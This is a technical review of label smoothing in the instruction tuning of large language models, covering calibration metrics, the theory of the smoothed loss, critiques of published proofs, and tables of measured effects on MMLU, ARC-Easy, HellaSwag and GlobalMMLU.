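# Label Smoothing in the Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models: Measured Effects on Calibration, Diversity and Accuracy

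## Instruction tuning, label smoothing and how calibration is measured

Label smoothing is a technique from image recognition for training classifiers, which are models that pick one option from a fixed list. Ordinary training pushes a classifier to give the correct option all of the probability. Label smoothing sets that target slightly lower, usually at about 0.9, and spreads the rest evenly over every option. A large language model is also a classifier, since it picks each next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. Since 2025, researchers have been testing label smoothing in instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that answers requests. They mainly hope to improve calibration, so that when the model gives an answer 80% probability, it is right about 80% of the time. Published tests use open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters (the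 adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

### From next-token prediction to instruction tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_i) over all tokens i, where z_i is the logit of token i. Even Gemma2-2B, a small open model that appears in several of the tests, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

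Training compares these probabilities with the recorded token, the one that comes next in the training text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, because no finite set of logits yields a probability of exactly 1. Raising the recorded token's probability therefore always reduces the loss further.

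Pretraining applies this loss to every token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, continues training on pairs of instructions and example answers. The loss is the same, but developers normally compute it only on the answer tokens. If the pair is "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is Paris", the model receives the question as input, but the loss starts at the first word of the answer. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes using the pretraining objective with the prompt's loss masked out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: the model should learn to respond to prompts, and loss on the prompt tokens wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise them.

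Computing the loss only on answer tokens is a convention, and some researchers dispute it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats it as one setting of a more general loss, in which prompt tokens have weight 0 and answer tokens have weight 1, and argues that ignoring the prompt may make a model worse at understanding unfamiliar prompts. Tests of label smoothing mostly follow the convention. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe the task as a separate classification problem at each answer position, with as many classes as the vocabulary has tokens. Under that description, label smoothing carries over directly from image classification and only changes the target at each answer position.

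### The smoothed target

Let V be the vocabulary size and β the smoothing rate, the share of the target that goes to the uniform distribution (some papers write ε or α). The ordinary target is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for every other token. The smoothed target is:

- recorded token: (1 − β) + β/V
- every other token: β/V

For example, if the vocabulary is "Paris", "Lyon", "Rome" and "banana", the recorded token is "Paris" and β = 0.1, the uniform part gives each token 0.1/4 = 0.025. "Paris" gets a further 0.9, so the target is (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). "Banana" gets the same probability as "Lyon" because the method doesn't distinguish between plausible and absurd mistakes.

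The loss is now the sum, over all tokens, of each token's negative log-probability multiplied by its target. Suppose one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and the other three tokens 0.01 each, while a second model gives 0.925 and 0.025 each. The first model has the lower ordinary loss (0.03 against 0.08), but the second has the lower smoothed loss (0.35 against 0.37), because smoothing heavily penalizes the first model's very low probabilities on the other three tokens.

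At a real vocabulary size, such as V = 256,000, smoothing with β = 0.1 gives the recorded token a target of almost exactly 0.9 and every other token about 0.0000004.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, "label smoothing" refers to a different technique. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024), for example, softens the label that records which of two answers a person preferred, not the next-token targets.

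### Confidence, calibration and their error measures

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it ranks first. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident.

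Nobody can check this at every exact value of confidence, since a finite test contains few answers at any one value. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts the answers into bins by confidence. Within each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

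Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct, and conf_b their average confidence. A hypothetical test of 100 answers, grouped into three bins of equal width, shows how the calculation works.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
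| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Above 0.67 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The ECE is 0.125, which some papers write as 12.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is badly overconfident. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin, and this adds to the error rather than offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere, because the formula takes absolute values. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. One of ECE's known weaknesses is that a model can score well even when its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

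Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the example it comes to 0.146. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, compute it with bins of about 100 answers each, so the bins cover confidence ranges of different widths. They also note that the plain average of the gaps can never exceed the RMS figure, which holds when both use the same bins. For one Gemma2-2B run, Huang and colleagues report an RMS error of 0.180 and an ECE of 0.343, so the two numbers cannot come from the same bins and the same averaging. It seems safest to compare their RMS figures only with one another.

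Entropy, the sum of −p × log p over all options, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. The maximum is 1.39 nats (2 bits, with base-2 logarithms) for four options and about 12.5 nats for 256,000 tokens.

Temperature scaling is the main alternative to label smoothing for reducing overconfidence. After training, all the logits are divided by a single positive number T, fitted on held-out data. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, but no value of T changes which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

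### Reading confidence from a language model

An image classifier gives one probability per category, and its confidence is the largest of these. A language model gives probabilities for tokens, but an answer usually takes more than one token. Researchers mainly handle this in two ways.

Confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. The experimenter gives the model the question with its options and considers only the probabilities of those options. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.30 for "A", 0.10 for "B", 0.05 each for "C" and "D", and 0.50 for all other tokens together. Dividing the four option probabilities by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 0.60. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that scores each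 candidate answer by its perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model) and normalises the scores over the options.

A model can match the smoothed target exactly and still show almost complete confidence on a multiple-choice test, because renormalising discards the probability on every token except the answer letters. Suppose the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, β = 0.1 and the recorded answer is C. The model gives "C" a probability of 0.9, and "A", "B" and "D" about 0.0000004 each. Nearly all of the remaining 0.1 is on the discarded tokens, so after renormalising, the confidence in C is above 0.99999. So if ECE falls on such a test after smoothing, the probabilities in the smoothed target can't directly explain it.

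Free-text answers need a different method because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which are different token sequences with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to the same question, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities. They use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form, then count how often each form occurs. If seven answers out of ten amount to Paris, two to Rome and one to Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. Calibration error is then calculated as before.

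The two readings can differ for the same model. The first depends on a few competing options at a single point, while the second depends on every token the model samples, including tokens that the first method discards, so a result from one does not automatically hold for the other. One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but Huang and colleagues point out that whether such statements can be trusted remains poorly understood.

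### Label smoothing before 2025

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing for image classification in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They worried that a network that learns to give full probability to every training label might fit the training data too closely, and that the very large logit differences this requires would make the network slow to adapt. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothing rate of 0.1 lowered their network's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. The gain was small, but the method added almost no computation, and other image researchers adopted it.

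Machine translation came next, and it is much closer to instruction tuning. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their English-to-German model picked each next token from a vocabulary of about 37,000. Without smoothing, it had a perplexity of 4.67 on held-out text and a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 25.3. Smoothing with β = 0.1 worsened perplexity to 4.92 but improved BLEU to 25.8. With β = 0.2, perplexity rose to 5.47 and BLEU was 25.7.

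These researchers wanted to improve accuracy. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) studied how label smoothing affects calibration and compared it with temperature scaling on three tasks.

| Task | ECE, ordinary target | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (β = 0.05) |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (β = 0.1) |
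| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (β = 0.1) |

Smoothing cut calibration error by at least half on all three tasks. Temperature scaling did slightly better on each, though in translation it could not reproduce all of smoothing's BLEU gain. Müller and colleagues also found a drawback in distillation, the practice of training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors (0.59%) than one trained with dropout (0.67%), another common safeguard against overfitting, but its student made more errors (0.91%) than the dropout teacher's student (0.74%). Their explanation is that smoothing erases information about which wrong answers resemble the right one.

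The translation result is the best early reason to expect smoothing to help language models, but instruction tuning is a different setting. The translation model was trained from scratch on smoothed targets and tested on its next-token predictions for the same kind of text. Instruction tuning starts from a pretrained model, and the usual tests are exam questions unlike most of the tuning data. Huang and colleagues began their comparisons because instruction tuning tends to produce overconfidence, and they wrote in 2025 that label smoothing "has yet to be widely adopted" at this stage.

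## Theory: what the smoothed loss asks of a language model

The smoothed target mixes two distributions, so the loss also splits into two parts. Write p_k for the probability that the model gives to token k, and y for the recorded token. Multiplying each −log p_k by its target and collecting terms gives:

smoothed loss = (1 − β) × (−log p_y) + β × (1/V) Σ_k (−log p_k)

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at slightly reduced weight. The second part is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which is the average of −log p_k over the vocabulary. It is lowest, at log V, when all tokens have equal probability, and it grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. For the model that gave "Paris" 0.97 and three other words 0.01 each, the two parts are 0.03 and 3.46 before weighting. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 3.46 = 0.37.

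*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* already contains this split. Many later papers write the second part as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's equals the second part minus log V. Subtracting this constant doesn't affect training, but it matters for one of the proofs below.

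Huang and colleagues' printed formula sums the divergence in the second part over N training examples and multiplies it by β/K, where K is the number of classes (V here). The multiplier should be β/N, because the divergence already contains the average over classes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, give the same split with the correct weight. With 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, the printed version would make the penalty about 31 times too weak. But the formula behind Huang and colleagues' training code has the right weight, so this looks like a misprint that doesn't affect their results.

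### The gradient and the optimum

Let t_k be the target for token k. The targets add up to 1, so the loss also equals log Σ exp(z_i) − Σ t_k z_k, where z_k is the logit of token k. Its derivative with respect to one logit is very simple:

gradient on z_k = p_k − t_k

Training lowers a logit when the token's probability is above its target and raises it when the probability is below.

Under ordinary cross-entropy the recorded token has a target of 1, which no finite logits can reach. The gradient therefore never becomes zero, training keeps widening the gap between the recorded token and the rest, and there is no finite optimum. (This holds for a context with one recorded continuation. If the same context recurred with different next tokens, the best probabilities would be their frequencies, but a position halfway through a long answer rarely recurs.)

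With smoothing, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap between the correct word's logit and the others, where every probability equals its target and the gradient is zero. In the four-word example, the target for "Paris" is 0.925, so a model at 0.97 has a gradient of +0.045 on "Paris" and −0.015 on each other word, and the next step makes it less confident. Under the ordinary target, the same model would have gradients of −0.03 and +0.01 and would become more confident.

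At the optimum all the other tokens have the same logit, and the recorded token's logit is higher by

gap = log(1 + V(1 − β)/β)

Müller and colleagues explain that smoothing encourages the gap between the correct logit and the others to be a constant that depends on the smoothing rate. The constant also depends on V. The table shows the optimum with β = 0.1 for the four-word example, ImageNet, and the 128,256-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models.

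| Options (V) | Target, recorded option | Target, each other option | Logit gap | Target entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.1 | 1.01 |
| 128,256 | 0.900001 | 0.00000078 | 14.0 | 1.50 |

So β = 0.1 has a different effect on a classifier with a few options than on a language model. With four options, the recorded option is 37 times as probable as any one rival at the optimum, a logit gap of 3.6. With 128,256 tokens, the ratio is more than a million to 1. A four-way classifier would need a β of about 0.0000035 to reach that ratio. A language model would need a β of about 0.9997 to bring its gap down to 3.6, which would leave the recorded token with almost no probability in the target.

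The smoothed target therefore hardly limits how strongly a language model may prefer the recorded token to any one alternative. But it puts a tenth of the probability elsewhere, nearly all of it on tokens that make no sense in context, which matters when sampling text from the model. The target's entropy of 1.5 nats is roughly that of four or five equally likely tokens, but about 1.41 of the 1.50 nats comes from the 128,255 tokens that share the remaining tenth.

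### A perfect fit is not a calibrated model

The smoothed loss has a less confident optimum than ordinary cross-entropy, which can make calibration worse. Suppose the next token is uncertain, with a true probability of 0.8 for one token and 0.2 for another. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at exactly those probabilities, so the model that minimizes it is perfectly calibrated. Xia and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is lowest at (1 − β) × the true probability + β/V. With β = 0.1 and the large vocabulary of a language model, this gives about 0.72 and 0.18. The model is then underconfident, because it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 72%.

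Smoothing can therefore improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence, which can come from too little training data or from test questions unlike the training data. If the model is not overconfident, smoothing makes next-token calibration worse.

When a test keeps only a few answer options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, a perfect fit to the smoothed target gives practically the same confidence as a perfect fit to the ordinary one. If the two tokens above are the options, 0.72 and 0.18 become 0.8 and 0.2, because the factor of 0.9 cancels and β/V is negligible. In a classifier with only four classes, smoothing would lower the top probability from 0.8 to 0.745, because each class's uniform share is 0.025.

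Any theoretical case for smoothing in instruction tuning must therefore concern imperfectly fitted models. Huang and colleagues offer one based on the size of the logits and the diversity of the model's internal features.

### The penalty on logit distances

The logit distance of a token is the highest logit minus that token's logit. If all the distances were zero, all tokens would be equally likely. Huang and colleagues state in Proposition 3.3 that the average distance lies between KL − log K and KL, up to additive constants, where KL is the divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's. They conclude that smoothing approximately penalises the average logit distance, and so discourages overconfidence.

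They adapt the result from Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, who studied calibration mainly in image models. The additive constants do real work here. For the four-word target the average distance is 2.71 and the KL divergence is 1.40, so the inequality fails if one reads it literally. It holds once the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, 2.79, takes the place of KL. In fact there is an exact relation:

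cross-entropy from uniform = average logit distance − log(highest probability)

When the model is confident, the last term is close to zero and the two quantities are nearly equal. At the optimum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they are 14.06 and 13.96. The core mathematics of the proposition is therefore sound, and the approximation is most accurate for the confident predictions that smoothing is meant to restrain.

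The link between this proposition and calibration is only suggestive, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy and the proposition does not involve accuracy. A penalty that shrinks logit distances improves calibration in an overconfident model and worsens it in an underconfident one. Liu and colleagues derived the result as a criticism of label smoothing. They argue that the penalty keeps pushing towards equal, uninformative logits however small the distances already are, which may prevent the best compromise between accuracy and calibration. Their alternative penalises only distances above a chosen margin.

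Averaging is also a problem for language models because four answer letters make up about 0.003% of a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The average distance could fall a long way while the distances between those letters stayed the same.

### Smoothing as a prior belief

Proposition 3.4 describes smoothing as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation of the vector of next-token probabilities at one position. MAP estimation chooses the vector that is most probable given both the data and a prior belief. The prior here is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for an unknown set of probabilities, with parameter 1 + b/V for every token. The logarithm of this prior adds (b/V) Σ log p_k to the log-probability of the recorded token, and the total is the smoothed loss with its sign reversed, up to a constant factor.

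The prior acts like b imaginary observations, spread evenly over the vocabulary and added to the single real one. The most probable vector then gives the recorded token a probability of (1 + b/V)/(1 + b), which equals the smoothed target when β = b/(1 + b). A smoothing rate of 0.1 corresponds to b = 0.11, about a ninth of an observation. Huang and colleagues use β for both quantities, so the β in their proof differs slightly from the smoothing rate.

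The algebra is correct, but it restates the loss and gives no reason to think the prior is good. Huang and colleagues adapt the proof from *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020). Zhang and Sabuncu assume the same prior for every input and call this assumption naive. For language the prior is very crude, since it gives "banana" the same probability as "Lyon". Zhang and Sabuncu present label smoothing as the simple case and argue for priors that depend on the input, which they obtain from a previously trained copy of the network.

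Huang and colleagues also claim that, because smoothing is MAP estimation, it can produce more separable and diverse features. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument. They cite a 2019 analysis by Łukasz Rajkowski, which is about the most probable way to partition data points into clusters under a Gaussian mixture model. The estimate in Proposition 3.4 is a vector of token probabilities, and a result about one MAP estimate does not necessarily apply to another. They also cite a 2024 paper by Chi, Fan and Rudnicky on how transformers handle longer inputs. Neither proposition contains a statement about features.

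Earlier work gives some reason to doubt the claim. Zhang and Sabuncu observe that the label-smoothing objective promotes uncertainty "but not confidence diversity", meaning variation between examples in the probability of the correct class. This is a different kind of diversity, so their observation doesn't directly contradict the claim. Müller and colleagues' results come closer to contradicting it. They plotted the features of image classifiers and found that smoothing pulled training examples of the same class into much tighter clusters, at equal distances from the other classes. On the validation images of CIFAR-100, the clusters spread out again. A language model has far more tokens than feature dimensions and cannot reproduce that geometry exactly, so it's hard to say whether smoothing would raise or lower its feature diversity.

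### The bound on calibration under distribution shift

Feature diversity matters to Huang and colleagues because of a theorem they borrow from Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. The theorem concerns a model that learns from one distribution of inputs and faces another at test time, much as a language model learns from instruction data and then sits an exam. In outline:

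calibration error on new data ≤ calibration error on training data + d/σ_min + further terms

Here calibration error is the mean squared difference between the model's output and that of an ideal calibrated predictor, and d is the number of features. σ_min is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to variance 1. It is close to zero when some features are nearly linear combinations of others and reaches 1 when all features are uncorrelated. The other terms account for the finite sample and the lowest error that any single predictor could achieve on both distributions together.

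Huang and colleagues reason that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, which lowers σ_min and raises the bound, and that smoothing works against this. Oh and colleagues prove the bound under strong conditions:

- There are two classes.
- The prediction is a sum of separate functions of each feature.
- Each feature has the same distribution in both settings, and every pair of features is jointly Gaussian.

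A softmax over a vocabulary violates the first two. Huang and colleagues restate the theorem for K classes without a new proof.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound is too loose to constrain the error. With features of variance 1, σ_min is at most 1, so d/σ_min is at least d. The error on the left is a mean squared difference between numbers from 0 to 1, so it can never exceed 1. For a model such as Gemma2-2B, with a hidden size of 2,304, the theorem would guarantee only that this error is below some number greater than 2,304. More diverse features lower that number, but this does not show that the error falls. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their bound seems "quite loose" in high dimensions and rely on experiments to support it. In one, they trained 111 small networks on artificial data and found that the two main quantities in the bound, once standardised and averaged, tracked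 the error on shifted data.

Their direct test of label smoothing is more useful than the theorem. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five related collections of harder or unusual images. Smoothing cut ECE from 0.065 to 0.048 on ImageNet. On the other five collections, it cut average ECE from 0.180 to 0.126 and barely changed average accuracy (59.5% to 59.6%). So smoothing while fine-tuning a pretrained model can improve calibration on data unlike the tuning data. Training on the soft predictions of a running average of the model's own weights reduced average ECE on those five collections further, to 0.079. All of these runs included the same constraint that encourages diverse features, so the comparison is not evidence that smoothing helps by making features more diverse. Huang and colleagues report no measurement of feature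 covariance in their language models either.

### From the whole vocabulary to four answer letters

None of this explains how smoothing could lower calibration error on multiple-choice tests, where confidence depends only on the answer options. Huang and colleagues used such tests, adapting the code for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The earlier experiments on images and translation didn't have this problem, because they measured confidence over the same options used in training.

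If the leading letter's logit exceeds each of the other three by a gap g, the letter's confidence after rescaling is 1/(1 + 3e^(−g)). A confidence of 0.7 requires a gap of about 1.9, 0.9 requires 3.3 and 0.99 requires 5.7. The smoothed optimum allows a gap of 14, so any benefit must come from how training approaches the optimum.

Label smoothing might lower a model's confidence in its answers by shrinking the overall scale of its logits. A language model computes all its logits from one internal vector, so it can't set them one at a time. Gemma2-2B, for instance, computes about 256,000 logits from 2,304 numbers. The easiest way to bring the recorded token's logit closer to those of a hundred thousand irrelevant tokens may be to shrink all the logits together. If the typical gap to an irrelevant token is 20 and training shrinks every logit by 30%, that gap becomes 14. A gap of 4 between answer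 letters becomes 2.8, and confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Temperature scaling with T = 1.43 would have the same effect. Müller and colleagues saw a similar change of scale in their CIFAR-100 classifier, whose feature projections reached much larger values without smoothing.

The gradient suggests another way smoothing could leave a narrower gap between the recorded token y and a rival r. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the direct push that widens this gap has size 1 − p_y + p_r. Smoothing reduces this push by exactly β, for any rival and any vocabulary size. If the recorded token has probability 0.95 and its main rival 0.03, the ordinary loss widens their gap with a push of 0.08, while the smoothed loss with β = 0.1 narrows it with a push of 0.02. With enough training, the rival would still fall to the level of the irrelevant tokens. But the upward push on each irrelevant token is never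 more than 0.00000078, and instruction tuning is usually short, so training may well stop while the gap is narrower than ordinary cross-entropy would have left it.

Xia and colleagues calculate that label smoothing holds down the top logit in proportion to the true probability that the top answer is correct. Answers that are likely to be correct therefore lose more confidence than likely mistakes. This may improve average calibration while making confidence a worse guide to which answers are right.

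Both routes seem plausible, but they do not follow from the propositions, and they depend on the effect carrying over to questions outside the tuning data. One could test them by comparing the logit gaps between answer letters in models tuned with and without smoothing. If the scale explanation is right, dividing the unsmoothed model's logits by a single temperature should reproduce most of the improvement.

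## Controlled comparisons on general instruction data

Two studies compare instruction tuning with and without label smoothing, using the same base models (pretrained but not yet instruction-tuned) and the same data. Huang and two colleagues ran the English study in 2025. In the 2026 multilingual study, a larger team that included all three repeated most of the training and tested in up to 42 languages. Both teams conclude that a smoothing rate of 0.1 lowers calibration error and leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Their measurements support the direction of this effect well, but its size is much less certain because one model accounts for most of the average improvement and some of the printed figures can't be right.

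The English study trained three base models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B, on three sets of instruction data. Alpaca contains about 52,000 requests with answers from an OpenAI model. OpenHermes is much larger and also consists mostly of synthetic answers, while Tulu3Mixture blends many sources. Training each model on each set, once with β = 0 and once with β = 0.1, gives nine matched pairs. Huang and colleagues tried smoothing rates up to 0.5, but their main table covers only 0 and 0.1. They report that smoothing helps smaller LLaMA models less. They also wrote a custom kernel to reduce the memory that the smoothed loss needs.

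Every run used batches of 128 examples and a dropout rate of 0.1. For each model, the team tried four learning rates and kept the best. They don't say what data they used to choose it, or whether they chose it separately for the smoothed and unsmoothed runs. If they chose separately, the two models in a pair may differ in learning rate as well as smoothing.

They then tested the models on the multiple-choice tests MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, with five solved examples before each question. HellaSwag questions require choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

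### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Smoothing helps only overconfident models, so it matters whether instruction tuning causes overconfidence. Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that calibration got significantly worse in every model they examined. They support this with reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, for openly available models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions are visibly overconfident on MMLU, whatever data their developers used. But developers often train such models further on human preferences, so these diagrams may not isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

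The multilingual study gives cleaner evidence because the team tuned all the models themselves and also measured the base models. The table shows ECE on the English part of GlobalMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, for models tuned without smoothing.

| Model | Base model | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on Tulu3Mixture | Tuned on OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.032 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.311 |
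| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.234 | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.074 |

The base models are well calibrated, and tuning increases their calibration error by a factor of 3 to 11. Accuracy changes much less. Gemma2-2B gained the most accuracy from tuning on OpenHermes, rising from 46.1% to 52.9%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) after tuning was 0.311, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would be about 84%.

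In Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuning worsened average calibration over 42 languages on GlobalMMLU for all nine combinations of model and tuning data. They say that tuning worsens calibration in all languages, but their tables contain exceptions. Tuning Mistral-7B on OpenHermes lowered its ECE from 0.060 to 0.043 in Arabic, from 0.070 to 0.042 in Bengali and from 0.057 to 0.043 in Persian.

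### MMLU with and without smoothing

In the English study, ECE on MMLU fell in all nine pairs.

| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | ECE, β = 0 | ECE, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.579 | 0.590 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Mistral-7B | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
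| Tulu3Mixture | LLaMA3-8B | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Gemma2-2B | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Label smoothing reduced average ECE from 0.171 to 0.044, but Gemma2-2B accounts for about three quarters of that improvement. Its ECE without smoothing was about 0.35 on all three datasets, several times that of the other models. For the two larger models, smoothing cut average ECE by about half, from 0.084 to 0.040.

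Average ECE after smoothing also varied with the tuning data. It was about 0.02 for models tuned on Tulu3Mixture and OpenHermes but 0.097 for those tuned on Alpaca. Alpaca is by far the smallest of the three datasets, so models may take fewer training steps on it, but it also differs in style and source, and no experiment separates these explanations.

Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds (the seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples), so we can't tell how much any one figure would change if they trained the same model again. The direction of the effect is more certain. ECE fell in all nine pairs, which would have a probability of 1 in 512 if smoothing did nothing and each pair were equally likely to go either way. The pairs share three base models and are not fully independent, so this probability is a little too low, but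 chance is still a poor explanation.

Accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.1 percentage points, and the average change was almost zero. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a single accuracy score a standard error of about 0.4 points before allowing for differences between training runs. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise. LLaMA3-8B lost accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points, so label smoothing may slightly reduce that model's accuracy.

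The team also plots two other error measures for models tuned on Tulu3Mixture and reports that smoothing lowers both, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure. Static calibration error uses the probability of every option instead of only the top one, and adaptive calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

### HellaSwag and ARC-Easy

On ARC-Easy, average ECE fell from 0.087 to 0.043, and every pair improved. The drop here does not depend on Gemma2-2B, since the average without it fell from 0.073 to 0.042. Accuracy changes ranged from −1.0 to +0.3 points. ARC-Easy is probably the most informative of the three tests for ordinary use, because the models answered 76% to 88% of the questions correctly and high confidence was therefore often justified.

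The HellaSwag results are harder to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the models tuned on Alpaca or Tulu3Mixture scored only 27% to 38%. A model that mostly guesses can achieve a low ECE by always having low confidence. Only Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B tuned on OpenHermes did much better, at about 55%. Smoothing lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.021 for that Mistral-7B model and from 0.063 to 0.038 for the LLaMA3-8B one.

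The HellaSwag results also appear to contain a copying error. For models tuned on Alpaca, the table gives Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B the same accuracy (0.302 without smoothing, 0.304 with it), the same ECE (0.127 and 0.087) and the same RMS error (0.160 and 0.124). Two models are very unlikely to agree on all six figures to three decimal places. Huang and colleagues repeat the figures in their conference slides. At least one of the two rows is therefore probably wrong, and only eight of the nine HellaSwag pairs can count as separate evidence. The MMLU and ARC-Easy columns have no such duplicates.

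### The multilingual study

Huang and colleagues used the same three sets of instruction data and nearly the same models, with Llama-3.1-8B in place of LLaMA3-8B. They added no training data in other languages. GlobalMMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages. The table shows averages over all 42 languages, with entropy measured over the four options.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy, β = 0 → 0.1 | ECE, β = 0 → 0.1 | Answer entropy, β = 0 → 0.1 |
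|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None (base) | 0.326 | 0.051 | 1.787 |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 0.370 → 0.368 | 0.242 → 0.170 | 1.111 → 1.302 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3Mixture | 0.359 → 0.360 | 0.185 → 0.043 | 1.247 → 1.717 |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 0.372 → 0.370 | 0.317 → 0.044 | 0.949 → 1.673 |
| Mistral-7B | None (base) | 0.354 | 0.041 | 1.855 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 0.348 → 0.355 | 0.192 → 0.159 | 1.251 → 1.290 |
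| Mistral-7B | Tulu3Mixture | 0.391 → 0.394 | 0.066 → 0.046 | 1.467 → 1.568 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 0.372 → 0.374 | 0.053 → 0.043 | 1.561 → 1.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 0.431 | 0.023 | 1.593 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 0.440 → 0.441 | 0.162 → 0.131 | 1.142 → 1.227 |
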